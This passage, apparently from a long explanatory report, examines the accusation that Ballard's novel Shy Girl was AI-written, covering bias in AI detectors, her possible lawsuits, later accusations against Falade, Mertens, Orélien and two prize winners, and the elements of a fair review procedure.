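Several commentators treat Ballard's career as over. The Drey Dossier refers to the institutions "ending this woman's career", and Foster describes it as destroyed, but these are predictions. Writing and selling a novel often takes longer than nine months, so a gap of this length would be unremarkable for any author, and Ballard could also be publishing under another name. She would probably find it harder to sell a book under her own name, since an editor who searched for her would find the accusation at once.

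### Why it mattered that she had no agent

An agent would probably have tried to change the contract before Ballard signed it, for example by limiting the originality warranty to what she knew. When the video spread in January, an agent could have told her to collect her drafts and messages, and could have raised the problem with Wildfire before a newspaper did. Journalists could also have contacted the agent. McIlroy gave up on interviewing Ballard partly because he couldn't find one.

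Ballard faced Hachette, a large company, alone. Rachel Noorda, a book industry researcher, pointed to this imbalance of power when she spoke to Publishers Weekly. She noted that Hachette restricts authors' use of AI but allows itself to generate short marketing texts with it. An author negotiating alone is poorly placed to question this difference.

However, agents do not always stand by an accused author. The Nigerian writer Jerry Falade reportedly received an offer of more than $2 million for a crime novel before his agents withdrew it from auction. According to The Pan African Review's *AI Learned from Human Writers. Now Human Writers Are on Trial*, the agents said they could no longer verify how the manuscript had developed. Falade denies using AI to write it. Agents also need publishers to trust the manuscripts they later submit for other clients.

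### Do such accusations fall harder on writers of colour?

Ballard is Black, and The Drey Dossier argues that coverage of the case has treated this as a minor detail. The newsletter also argues that AI detectors are biased against some kinds of English and, separately, that publishers give new authors of colour smaller advances, less marketing and less protection when something goes wrong.

For the first, it cites a Stanford study in which detectors wrongly flagged a lot of writing by non-native English speakers, and a study in *Nature* that found that language models are biased against African American English. The Stanford finding does not obviously apply to an American novelist. The *Nature* study examined language models' bias against the dialect, not whether detectors tend to label it as AI text.

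Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested detectors more directly by running four open-source programs on human writing from different groups. They scored each program by F1, which combines two measures of accuracy and has a maximum of 1. The best program on school essays scored 0.93 for Black students and 0.92 for white students, but it scored only 0.27 on samples of African American English, compared with 0.47 for standard American English. So it had trouble with the dialect rather than with Black writers in general.

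The lines that critics and admirers quote from *Shy Girl* are in standard English, and The Drey Dossier says it makes no claim about how Ballard writes. Pangram was not one of the four programs, and it flagged none of the older African articles in Whitcomb's test. The research therefore gives little reason to think that a detector misread *Shy Girl* because of Ballard's race.

People may be biased even when AI-detection software is not. In a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, Black teenagers were twice as likely as white or Latino teenagers to say their schools had flagged their writing as AI-generated. Experts told Education Week (2024) that either the detectors or the teachers could be the cause.

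In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman studied human suspicion alone. They showed participants press releases from invented freelance writers, varying the names and photographs. They found some signs that people suspect men more than women, and foreign writers more than American ones, but their summary lists no such difference between Black and white writers. Suspicion lowered a writer's ratings and chances of being hired in every group. The experiment on race used only men's names and the one on gender only white people's, so neither tested how readers treat a Black woman.

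The case that authors are protected unequally depends mostly on comparisons. The Drey Dossier contrasts Ballard with McIlroy, whose book returned to sale within days after an executive at the distributor, Ingram, stepped in. Ingram's ordinary appeals can take up to 14 business days, so the quick return is good evidence that contacts help. Race can affect who has such contacts, but comparing two people cannot separate the effect of race from that of McIlroy's long career in the industry.

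Later accusations have strengthened the impression of a pattern. Global Voices (2026) describes suspicion of a Caribbean prize winner and of Sharma Taylor, a Jamaican judge whom critics accused of using AI for a blurb about the winning story. Falade says racial bias shaped the response to his novel. Slate's *The AI Book Scandal Rocking Publishing*, a podcast episode on *Shy Girl*, blamed the industry for being unprepared. A later episode of the podcast argued that such scandals target writers and academics of colour, while white offenders soon drop out of the news. Its guest was The Drey Dossier, so the episode is not an independent source for the argument.

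A list of well-known cases cannot show that writers of colour face more accusations, or worse consequences, without a count of accused white writers and what happened to them, which nobody appears to have made. There is better evidence that Ballard received racist abuse than that racism caused the accusation, although the evidence of abuse also rests largely on litlaughluv's description.

### Has Ballard sued anyone?

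Ballard reportedly said she was "pursuing legal action". Publishers Weekly quotes the phrase without naming a target, and most other reports take her to mean the editor. In *News Summary*, an article for the Alliance of Independent Authors, Holloway instead wrote, "She is now suing Hachette", and the headline repeated the claim. The article does not name a court or quote a complaint. It came out within days of the cancellation, so most likely somebody read "pursuing legal action" as a lawsuit and assumed that the publisher was the target.

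The phrase can also mean hiring a lawyer or sending a letter of demand. On 10 November 2026, 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report, still described her as seeking legal action and mentioned no filing. A private settlement would leave no public record, and news coverage can miss a small case in a county court, so only a search of the court dockets could rule out a filed case.

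Some of her time is running out. Ballard lives in California, and her contract is probably with Hachette's British company, so the usual limits would be roughly these:

| Claim | Usual time limit | Likely deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Against the editor, on a spoken agreement | Two years in California | February 2027 at the latest |
| Against the editor, on a written agreement | Four years in California | February 2029 at the latest |
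| Against Hachette, for breach of contract | Six years in England | March 2032 |
| Defamation | One year in California, New York and England | January to March 2027, depending on the statement |
| Copyright infringement | Three years in the United States | Early 2029 |

A court may start the limitation period later if the victim could not have discovered the wrong at the time. That could help Ballard in a claim against the editor, since she says she learned of the AI use only afterwards. It would not help much with defamation, because the accusations were public from the start.

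### A claim against the editor

To win a claim for breach of contract, Ballard would have to prove that she had an agreement with the editor, that the editor broke it by using AI, and that she lost money as a result. If the editor was an unpaid volunteer from her writing group, as her January comment suggests, there may have been no contract at all, because a contract requires each side to give something in return. She might then argue that the editor deceived her by presenting a chatbot's sentences as their own work, but she would need evidence of what the editor told her.

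Ballard could also find it difficult to show that using AI broke the agreement. Unless she and the editor had discussed AI, the editor could reply that she asked for better prose and never said how to produce it. Her best answer is that anyone who hires a person to edit a novel is paying for that person's judgement.

The editor's strongest defence is that a loss this large was unforeseeable. Courts generally award only losses that both sides could reasonably have foreseen when they made the contract. Somebody helping with a self-published novel before February 2025 could hardly have foreseen a Hachette deal, let alone its collapse after a call from The New York Times. Ballard might recover the editing fee and the cost of redoing the work, but nothing for the cancelled editions.

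The editor could also blame Ballard for publishing the text without a careful final check, a difficulty that Foster acknowledges despite sympathizing with her.

Her explanation is the basis of this claim rather than a concession. But she would have to prove it, and the editor's lawyer would ask why she said in January only that AI use was possible. If the passages turned out to be human writing, she would have no claim. A lawsuit could be worthwhile even if it recovered very little money, because a court can order the other side to hand over messages and chatbot records. Those could support her account better than anything now public.

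### A contract claim against Hachette

Ballard would have to show that she kept to the contract, that Hachette broke it and that the breach caused her a loss. The Authors Guild has published an opinion that favours her, saying that cancelling a contract or pulling a book solely because of accusations or detector results would be "a material contract breach", one serious enough to justify ending the contract and claiming damages.

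The Guild represents authors, and its statement cannot be true of every contract, since many let a publisher drop a book for almost any reason. The statement also depends on the word "solely". Hachette says it did a long analysis, but has never said what that involved. Foster writes that the company used three detectors, Pangram, Originality and ZeroGPT, and all of them found AI text. McIlroy used nearly the same three, with GPTZero in place of ZeroGPT, so Foster may have attributed McIlroy's tests to Hachette. In a lawsuit, Ballard could ask for Hachette's internal records to find out what its analysis involved.

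Hachette would probably first cite its discretion to stop publishing, so it wouldn't have to prove anything about AI. If that failed, it could argue that Ballard had broken the originality warranty. Her explanation is most damaging on this point, because Hachette could quote her public comment and reported email as evidence that AI text got into the book.

In reply, Ballard could point out that her comment about a possible AI edit was public in January and that Wildfire went on selling the novel for about two months. Under English law, a company that learns of a breach and carries on as before can lose the right to end the contract over it, although it can still claim damages. But Ballard would have to prove that Hachette knew the relevant facts, and nobody has shown that anyone there saw the comment.

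Ballard might not recover much money even if she sued and won. Her obvious losses are any unpaid part of the advance and the royalties she would have earned. Courts seldom award damages for distress in contract cases. English courts have sometimes compensated writers and performers for the loss of publicity promised in a contract, which might help her with the British edition. Getting the rights back could be worth more to her than the money.

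### Defamation and interference

In *The "AI Detector" as Defamation Machine*, an opinion article of 3 April 2026, James Taranto, the editorial features editor of The Wall Street Journal, concluded that Ballard might be able to sue her accusers for defamation, "tortious interference" and copyright violation. He criticised Pangram's reliability and questioned whether it was sincere about protecting editorial integrity. He credited the blogger Audrey Hinson, who writes The Drey Dossier, with discovering that Pangram had scanned a file from a piracy site.

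Pangram does not appear to have answered Taranto directly. Its defenders would point to Jabarian and Imas's test, in which the detector made no errors on human-written novel excerpts. That test also counts against Foster's complaint that nobody has independently checked the detector, though it cannot confirm the result for this book. Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) reported in September that people had credited the detector with exposing AI use at The New York Times and Taranto's newspaper, the Journal. This is awkward for the Journal, but it does not show that Pangram was right about *Shy Girl*.

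To win a defamation case in the United States, Ballard would need to prove that somebody published a false statement of fact about her, was at least careless in doing so, and harmed her reputation. Many of the accusations are not clearly statements of fact. In the title of the frankie's shelf video, its maker claims only to be "pretty sure", and the video includes the passages that led to that opinion. American courts usually protect an opinion if the speaker discloses the facts behind it.

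Spero's post is closer to a factual claim. It reads in part "Pangram says this book is largely AI-generated". That accurately reports the software's output, even if the software was wrong, but Ballard could argue that readers took it to mean she had passed off a chatbot's work as her own.

A court might also treat Ballard as a public figure for this controversy, because she had promoted the book and answered her critics in public. She would then have to prove that the accuser knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Spero told The New York Times that he was very confident in the result, so this would be hard to prove against him. Ballard's best reply is that her accusers made her famous, so they cannot use her fame as a defence.

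Her own explanation is an even bigger problem for a defamation claim, because a true statement is not defamatory. If an editor rewrote the novel with AI, it may be true that the book is largely AI-generated. She could still sue over a false claim that she had used AI herself or lied about it. Such a case against the news outlets would be weak, because most of their reports described suspicions and included her denial.

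A weak defamation claim can also be expensive. California and New York let people who are sued over public debate ask for an early dismissal, and a claimant who loses at that stage may have to pay their legal fees. In England the accuser has to prove the statement was true, which would suit Ballard better. But her main accusers appear to be American, so an English court might refuse the case, and American courts will not enforce a foreign libel judgment that doesn't meet their own standards for protecting speech.

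Tortious interference means wrongly causing somebody to break or abandon a contract. Ballard would have to show that the accuser knew about her deal with Hachette, meant to disrupt it and succeeded. McIlroy did know about it, and he wanted the story to appear before the American release. That shows he wanted timely publicity, but it doesn't show he wanted Hachette to cancel, and he has since criticised the company's treatment of her. Passing on truthful information is generally lawful even if it causes a contract to collapse, so her explanation about the editor would weaken this claim too. And if the contract allowed Hachette to drop the book, there may have been no breach.

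### Copyright in the scanned copies

The copyright claim Taranto suggests would not address who used AI. Ballard would have to prove that she owns a relevant right in the novel and that somebody copied the novel without permission. She would normally need to register the book with the US Copyright Office before suing. If she had granted Wildfire exclusive rights, she could probably still sue because she was entitled to royalties.

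Pangram may have copied the text twice, once by running the file through its software and once by posting a report that displayed passages from it. The case against McIlroy is weaker. He told The Drey Dossier that his friend's first file would not open because of "some strange encryption", and that a second file, from a different source, worked. The newsletter treats the request for an unprotected copy as a sign of piracy, but some shops sell ebooks without copy protection, and McIlroy says his friend told him the copy was purchased.

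The main defence would be fair use, the American rule that permits some copying for purposes such as criticism and research. In 2009 a federal appeals court applied it to Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that stored students' complete essays. Pangram could argue that it also used the text only for analysis, and that nobody would read a detector report instead of buying the novel. Ballard would reply that Turnitin received the essays from schools and students, not from a pirate site. The source can matter. In a case led by the novelist Andrea Bartz against the AI company Anthropic, a judge ruled in 2025 that training AI on books could be fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

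Ballard could not expect anything on that scale for one book. If she registered the book's copyright in time, a court could award between $750 and $30,000, or up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement. If she did not, she would have to prove an actual loss. The copying itself probably cost her very little, because a scan of a legally bought copy could have produced the same score and the same cancellation.

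If Ballard's explanation is true, she could claim to own less of the novel, because her copyright would not cover a chatbot's wording. To register the book accurately, she would first have to work out which sentences in the published version were hers.

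## How were authors accused after Ballard treated?

Two short-story prizes examined the drafts of winners accused of using AI and let them keep their awards. Two accused novelists, Jerry Falade and Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, lost large book deals when their agents withdrew their manuscripts, and a German publisher cancelled its edition of a novel by a third, Thélyson Orélien. All five writers disputed the accusation.

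| Author | Who accused | Evidence | Asked before the decision? | Author's reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falade (novel) | An editor | Unclear; his agent says his answers conflicted | Yes, by his agents | Denial; says he has dated drafts, notes and messages | Agents withdrew the book |
| Mertens (novel) | A British publisher | Pangram result | Yes, by her agent | Denial, eleven drafts, a notebook | Agent dropped her and undid the deals |
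| Orélien (novel) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear whether the German publisher asked | Began collecting evidence, then stopped | German edition cancelled |
| Jamir Nazir (Commonwealth prize) | Readers online | Style, Pangram result, a chatbot's opinion | Yes | Interview, drafts, notes | Cleared; won the overall prize |
| Simbarashe Kundizeza (Caine Prize) | The Atlantic | Pangram result | Yes | Interview, four draft files | Cleared; kept the prize |

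All five cases reached the news. When an agent quietly turns down a manuscript because it looks AI-written, reporters have nothing to find, so these cases cannot show how agents and publishers usually respond.

### Jerry Falade

Falade is a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University. In the summer of 2026, Minotaur Books, a crime imprint of Macmillan, beat 13 other publishers in an auction for his first novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and a second book. SmarterArticles puts the reported price at $2.4 million. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) reports that he was also receiving offers for film and foreign rights. On 29 July his agents at Europa Content withdrew the manuscript.

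Falade's agent, Marc Gerald, told The Bookseller that an editor had raised concerns halfway through the submission process, when publishers read a manuscript and bid for it. According to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026), Gerald said Falade then gave conflicting answers about AI. The agents told publishers by email that they were "no longer able to authenticate" how the manuscript had developed. Varani's *Un crime che vale due milioni* (2026), an Italian news report, gives the same reason.

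The agents complained about Falade's answers and his records, but did not say that AI had written the novel. The strength of their complaint depends on how his answers changed. Gerald's quoted remarks would fit an author who first said he never opened a chatbot and later remembered asking one for a synonym, but they would also fit one who denied everything and then admitted to generating chapters.

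"Definitely innocent!!!" Falade wrote on social media. He said he had time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book's development. Such records could support his denial, but nobody independent is known to have examined them, and it is unclear whether the agents looked at them before withdrawing the book.

Falade also told The Bookseller he was worried that somebody had put his book through a faulty AI detector. Gerald denied this, but KERA's summary does not make clear whether he meant that nobody had used a detector or that the detector was not faulty.

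Minotaur did not respond to KERA. It may have had little to decide, because publishers often announce a deal weeks before anyone signs a contract. If Falade had not signed, his agents could end the deal by withdrawing the manuscript.

### Kathryn O'Connor Mertens

Mertens, a Canadian-born writer who lives in England, had a first novel on offer in several countries in November 2026. *Wild Horse Country* is a love story set at a wild horse sanctuary in Nevada. Her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, dropped her after a British publisher scanned the book with Pangram and reported a worrying result.

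O'Keefe explained this in a letter to colleagues. The journalist Jeff Sneider printed it in his newsletter, and Kathleen Schmidt reposted it on Substack. The letter is the most detailed public account of how anyone in the book trade reached such a decision.

O'Keefe had asked Mertens about AI in their first call, and Mertens said she had not used it. The agency's contract banned AI for anything beyond background research. O'Keefe also ran portions of the novel through two other AI detectors, from Grammarly and Winston, and both labelled them human-written.

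When the publisher raised concerns, Mertens said she had used Grammarly for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but had not used a large language model for her prose. She gave O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans. O'Keefe acknowledged all of this in the letter, but wrote that there was still "a significant question-mark over the novel". She ended the relationship "out of an abundance of caution" and promised to undo every deal already agreed.

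According to the letter, O'Keefe learned of the concerns at nine that morning, which means she heard Mertens's answer, consulted the agency's two managing directors and dropped Mertens within a day. O'Keefe does not mention trying to compare the eleven drafts of the novel, and hardly anyone could do so in that time.

Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged a book that two other detectors had passed. O'Keefe tested only portions, so any AI text could have been elsewhere. The other detectors could also be worse at catching AI text, or Pangram could have been wrong. The letter is not enough to choose between these explanations, because O'Keefe gives no AI score and does not say how much of the novel the publisher scanned. The drafts might have helped by showing whether the flagged pages had developed gradually.

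The deals included a two-book "pre-empt" (an offer high enough to head off an auction) from the German publisher Ullstein and offers from the Netherlands and Italy, according to Entangled Text's *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026). One of Sneider's sources said the American rights had been about to sell for "a ton" of money. Mertens is taking legal advice. She said in a statement reported in The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* that her drafts, handwritten notes and research show she wrote the novel herself.

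### Thélyson Orélien

Most of the available detail about Orélien comes from the news pages of Entangled Text, which sells AI software to novelists, so it deserves more caution than O'Keefe's letter or the prizes' own statements.

The Quebec writer Orélien published his novel *C'était ça ou mourir* with Éditions du Boréal. In October 2026 the book dropped out of contention for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award, over AI allegations and separate claims of plagiarism. Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reports that Boréal confirmed Orélien had given up compiling evidence that he had not used AI. Sales of the novel were slowing by then.

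Giving up left the accusation without a documented answer, but it was not an admission. He may not have kept enough drafts, or he may have decided that no file would persuade people who had already made up their minds.

The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition, planned for spring 2027. Rowohlt cited undisclosed use of generative AI and said that such use undermines authorship, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). By citing undisclosed use, Rowohlt treated the allegation as established. It is unclear what convinced the company. It could have scanned the text or learned something from Boréal. If it relied mainly on Orélien's failure to prove his innocence, it treated missing evidence as proof that he had used AI.

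### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The London-based Commonwealth Foundation runs this prize for unpublished fiction from Commonwealth countries. Entry is free, and judges do not see writers' names. On 13 May 2026 the Foundation announced five regional winners from 7,806 entries. The Caribbean winner was Jamir Nazir of Trinidad and Tobago, for "The Serpent in the Grove", in which a poor farmer plots to murder his wife. The literary magazine Granta published the winning stories online.

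Five days later Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted that "a 100% AI generated story" appeared to have won. Global Voices' *The Serpent in the Code* (2026) reproduces the post. According to Scroll.in, the writer and researcher Nabeel S Qureshi also pointed to passages he considered typical of ChatGPT.

Pangram's detector then processed every winning story since 2012, without the authors' permission. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026), an essay critical of the accusations, reports that the detector flagged Nazir's story and stories by two other writers as containing at least some AI text. A Pangram researcher said no story from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. Like Whitcomb's test on older African articles, this is some evidence against bias in the detector, unless Pangram had trained it on the same stories.

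Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), said in a statement that the magazine had shown the story to Anthropic's Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though it picked out two passages that seemed more likely to be human. This is weak evidence, because a general chatbot is not an AI detector and Rausing gave no error rate for its answers. She accepted that the criticism of the writers might reflect AI bias, and kept the stories online while the Foundation decided.

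The Foundation initially vouched for its writers. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, a statement of 19 May, its director-general, Farook (2026), said that all the shortlisted writers had personally denied using AI and that the Foundation had "confirmed this" after consulting them further. Farook added that the prize had to "operate on the principle of trust" until a reliable method of detection existed. On 22 May Farook promised a full review.

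During its month-long review, the Foundation interviewed all five regional winners about how they had written their stories, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June.

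The Foundation used no AI detectors. Farook cited concerns about consent and ownership when a prize handles unpublished work. This is a good reason not to scan thousands of entries, but a poor one for not scanning the five winning stories. Those were already on Granta's website, and their authors were cooperating with the review, so the Foundation could have asked them for consent.

It was also checking its own prize, a month after publicly backing the writers. It has not published the drafts, so outsiders cannot verify its account of what the documents showed.

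Nazir's way of working makes the documents harder to interpret. He told The Observer that because of health conditions he writes with speech-to-text software "followed by minimal keyboard editing", a remark that RealClearBooks' *Don't Sleep on Readers* (2026) repeats with some suspicion. A dictated story, like one pasted from a chatbot, may have few intermediate drafts and appear on the page in long blocks. Farook's statement does not mention dictation, so it is unclear how the reviewers dealt with this.

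The clearance did not save the partnership with Granta. Granta must have decided to change its policy by 22 June, when Farook answered a question about it, and possibly before it knew the result. Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) suggests instead that the magazine distanced itself even after the Foundation had cleared the winners. The Foundation later postponed the opening of the 2027 prize from autumn to January to revise its rules, according to The Lagos Review's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize delayed until 2027 over AI concerns* (2026).

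### The Caine Prize

The same problem arose with another prize in October. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, had just won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". In The Atlantic, Vauhini Vara reported that Pangram had labelled the whole story as AI text except for an excerpt from another author's poem. *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that Kundizeza denied using AI and said his family's experiences had inspired the story. He also suggested that AI detectors were biased against African writers.

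The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October and published the result on 11 November. Its staff interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts, which records when a file was created and edited. The four Word documents represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza had worked on the story from April to June 2025 and corresponded at length with the poet whose work inspired it.

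This investigation was stronger than the Commonwealth Foundation's because an outsider examined the files and the prize published some of the findings. Twenty-seven hours is a plausible time for writing a short story and far longer than pasting one in would take, but Word's record of editing time does not distinguish typing new sentences from copying them from another window. The correspondence with the poet is harder to dismiss, although it is better evidence of where the idea came from than of who wrote each sentence.

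The board rightly said only that it "found no evidence" that AI had produced the story, whereas the Foundation had declared that AI was not used. The board also said that detectors alone are not a reliable basis for deciding authorship. That is a reason not to conclude from Pangram's result that Kundizeza used AI, but it does not explain the result. Pangram had correctly classified the poem as human-written, so it was not labelling everything as AI.

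Kundizeza said he was "relieved", but that the investigation "was not necessary in the first place", according to Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*. On 5 December, after the review, Bartlett (2026), in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, still reported questions about racial bias, detector reliability and who gets to define human writing.

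For its 2027 award, the Caine Prize will require AI declarations for submitted stories and from shortlisted writers. It will also give judges guidance on raising concerns and publish a procedure for reviewing those concerns.

### Proof, disclosure or missing records?

No direct proof of AI use, such as a chatbot history or a prompt left in the manuscript, is known in any of the five cases. The decisions were made for different reasons.

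Falade's agents acted because they could not document how he had written the book. SmarterArticles says that the manuscript "failed to be provable", but this omits Gerald's statement that Falade's answers had changed. The changed answers matter because an agent can still believe an author who lacks records, but has little to tell a publisher once that trust is gone.

Mertens did have records, but O'Keefe gave more weight to Pangram's result, which she said contradicted Mertens's account. She did not say that AI had written the novel. Suspicion was enough, because the agency would not represent "AI generated or enhanced" work and O'Keefe could no longer assure buyers that this book was neither.

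Only Rowohlt reportedly gave non-disclosure as its reason. Disclosure rules depend on authors being willing to disclose their use of AI, and some are not. Coral Hart, who told The Guardian that she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, advises other authors not to disclose it. A publisher that asks for disclosure will therefore still have to investigate authors who don't report using AI.

The prize organizers decided on the basis of documents, as Falade's agents said they wanted to, so drafts and notes were enough to clear Nazir and Kundizeza. Similar evidence did not save Mertens. This may be partly because prize organizers who have already named a winner need a reason to take the award away, while an agent needs a reason to keep selling a book and has to persuade editors in several countries who could easily buy something else.

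The prize and the agent also had different interests. A prize that clears its winner vindicates its own judges, while an agent who stands by a disputed author risks losing the trust of editors her other clients depend on. Their conflicting decisions may reflect these interests as much as the strength of the evidence.

Inconsistent testing makes matters worse. O'Keefe used two detectors and the publisher used a third, so a manuscript could pass at the agency and fail at the publishing house. In the opinion piece *Literary agents need a united approach on AI detection*, literary scout Farber argues for collective action as "industry witch hunts explode". A common test would prevent some of these conflicting results, but if the chosen detector were wrong about an author, every agency would make the same mistake.

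An accusation does not always end in a withdrawal. KERA mentions *Daggermouth*, a popular dystopian romance whose publisher denied claims that it was AI-written.

### Was Ballard treated differently?

Falade, Mertens, Nazir and Kundizeza all had a chance to answer the accusations before the people responsible for their work made a decision. It is not known whether Hachette gave Ballard the same chance, so the comparison cannot show that she was treated worse in this respect. Mertens had less than a day to answer, no longer than the time between the newspaper's call to Hachette and the cancellation.

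The cases differ more clearly in how fully the reasons were explained. O'Keefe described the result that worried her, what she had checked beforehand and what Mertens said in reply. The Caine Prize published its main findings. Hachette referred to a long analysis but did not release it. Ballard has therefore had less to respond to than Mertens, even though Ballard's novel had been on sale for four months and Mertens's never reached shops.

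Ballard's defence is also different. A review that found no sign of AI could clear Kundizeza, but it would contradict Ballard's explanation, as most newspapers reported it in March, that an editor had used AI. Neither prize had to establish who had added AI wording to a text.

There is no good evidence that Ballard's case caused any of the later decisions. KERA's report on Falade and *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago who won prize* (Gibbs and Coto, 2026) both mention *Shy Girl*, but the reporters made the comparisons themselves. O'Keefe's letter does not refer to Ballard or Hachette. The Commonwealth Foundation attributed the review of its rules to the allegations against its own winners, and the Caine Prize announced its new measures along with its decision on Kundizeza.

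## What would a fair procedure have required of Hachette?

A fair procedure would have required Hachette to tell Ballard what it suspected, show her the evidence, give her time to answer, and explain its decision. Hachette may have done some or all of this privately, but outsiders cannot tell because it has publicly described only a long analysis.

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the federal and state governments to take away life, liberty or property without "due process of law", but they do not bind private companies such as Hachette. Ballard's legal rights against Hachette come from her contract, which may have allowed the company to drop the novel without asking her anything. Whether it should have asked her anyway is an ethical question, and courts, universities and academic journals have had to answer similar ones.

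### The parts of a fair procedure

| Part | What it would have meant here | What Hachette did |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A private message to Ballard before any decision | Unknown |
| Sight of the evidence | The disputed passages, the detector reports and whatever The New York Times supplied | Unknown |
| Time to answer | Enough days to find old files and consult a lawyer | Unknown; about a day at most if the review began on 18 March |
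| An impartial decision-maker | Somebody who had not bought the book and did not have to deal with the press | Unknown; Hachette has not said who decided |
| A standard of proof | A statement of how sure Hachette had to be, and of what | None published |
| A proportionate penalty | The mildest measure that would solve the problem | Dropped both editions; financial terms unknown |
| Reasons | An explanation of what the analysis found | None published; Ballard may have received one |
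| Review | A way to reopen the decision if new evidence appeared | Unknown; none announced |

The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question*, guidance for writers published the month after the cancellation, lists some of the same gaps. The Guild did not know what evidence the newspaper brought, what Hachette's review involved or whether Ballard had a chance to respond.

Seeing the evidence matters because a general accusation of AI use is almost impossible to answer. An author who hears only that a detector flagged 78% of a novel can do little but deny using AI. With a list of the flagged passages, she could look for each one in her own manuscript. She would also need to know which detector produced the result. The Authors Guild tested five detectors on ten of its own articles, all from 2022 or earlier. Pangram gave every article an AI score of 0%, while Sidekicker gave every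 article at least 71%.

British universities have already made some of the mistakes that a publisher could make. jadethehooman's *The Problem With Proving You Wrote It* describes three cases that the student ombudsman for England and Wales published in July 2025. In the first, a university did not show an international student the evidence before interviewing them, and dismissed their explanation that they had used Grammarly. The ombudsman upheld the complaint in full. In the second case, a student told the interview panel that they had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The third student, who was autistic, was penalised and cleared only when the university reconsidered the case.

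The case of the student with the synonyms is the closest to Ballard's. Each gave an explanation that some people took for a confession, and a careful decision-maker would have asked what she meant by it.

The standard of proof is harder to set because Hachette had to decide both whether the book contained a substantial amount of AI text and whether Ballard had put it there or known about it. "More likely than not" seems a reasonable standard for the first question, which concerns what a company is willing to sell. A finding against Ballard personally could follow her for the rest of her career, so it should require stronger evidence, and no detector can supply it. Detector companies are cautious even about the first question. According to jadethehooman, Originality's terms forbid customers to use its results as the only basis for a decision that could significantly affect a writer.

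No publisher can be fully impartial about its own book. Hachette stood to lose money by dropping *Shy Girl* and readers' goodwill by keeping it, and its own editors had worked on the text. It could have given the decision to a senior editor from another division, or asked an outsider for a written opinion first. Nobody would expect it to set up a tribunal, since companies judge their own contracts all the time.

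### How much procedure is enough?

American courts have a well-known test for this, from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in Mathews v. Eldridge. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without giving him a hearing first, and he argued that this was unconstitutional. The Court weighed three factors:

1. what the person stands to lose;
2. the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far further safeguards would reduce it;
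3. what those safeguards would cost the government.

Even Eldridge, who lost the leading case on this subject, had a chance to answer before his payments stopped. The agency told him its provisional decision and the reasons for it, and he replied in writing. He could also have had a full hearing afterwards and recovered any money wrongly withheld.

The test does not bind Hachette, but its factors are useful for thinking about any institution. Ballard had more to lose than the income from one book, and the loss would be hard to reverse. Back payments could have made up most of what Eldridge lost. If Hachette later announced that it had been wrong, the news would not reach everyone who had read the first announcement, and Ballard would still have missed the months when readers were most interested in the novel.

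Good detectors seldom mistake human fiction for AI text, so Hachette's risk of wrongly concluding that the book contained AI text may have been fairly low. Its risk of being wrong about whether Ballard had used a chatbot herself was much higher, since nothing in the text shows who used one. Asking her was an unusually valuable safeguard because she was the person most likely to have the manuscript from before the edit.

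A fair procedure would have done Hachette little harm. The American release was still five to nine weeks away when the newspaper called, depending on which reported date was current. At the rate the British edition was selling, a four-week pause would have cost less than £6,000 in print sales at the cover price. The greater harm would have been a report in The New York Times that Hachette was still considering the matter.

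Lawyers sometimes turn the test into a rough inequality. A safeguard is worth having if

r × L > C,

where r is the amount by which it reduces the chance of a wrong decision, L is the loss that a wrong decision would cause and C is the cost of the safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wrongful cancellation would do $100,000 of harm and that a month's delay would cost $10,000. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a mistake by more than 10 percentage points. An email to Ballard with the evidence attached would cost almost nothing, so even a tiny reduction would justify it. A full hearing with lawyers and expert witnesses would be much harder to defend for a novel that had sold 1,800 copies.

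### How academic journals deal with suspected AI use

Journals were handling disputed authorship long before trade publishers had to deal with chatbots. Many follow the guidelines and flowcharts for editors from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership organisation.

Zhou and Soulière (2025), who both have roles at COPE but were giving their own views, recommend three steps when an editor suspects undisclosed AI use:

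1. Write to the author in a neutral tone, saying that features of the manuscript are consistent with AI assistance and asking whether they used any.
2. Make clear that the aim is transparency, and do not reject the manuscript on suspicion alone.
3. Act in proportion to the evidence. If the author cannot resolve the concerns, the editor may reject the manuscript, and evidence of misconduct may go to the author's institution.

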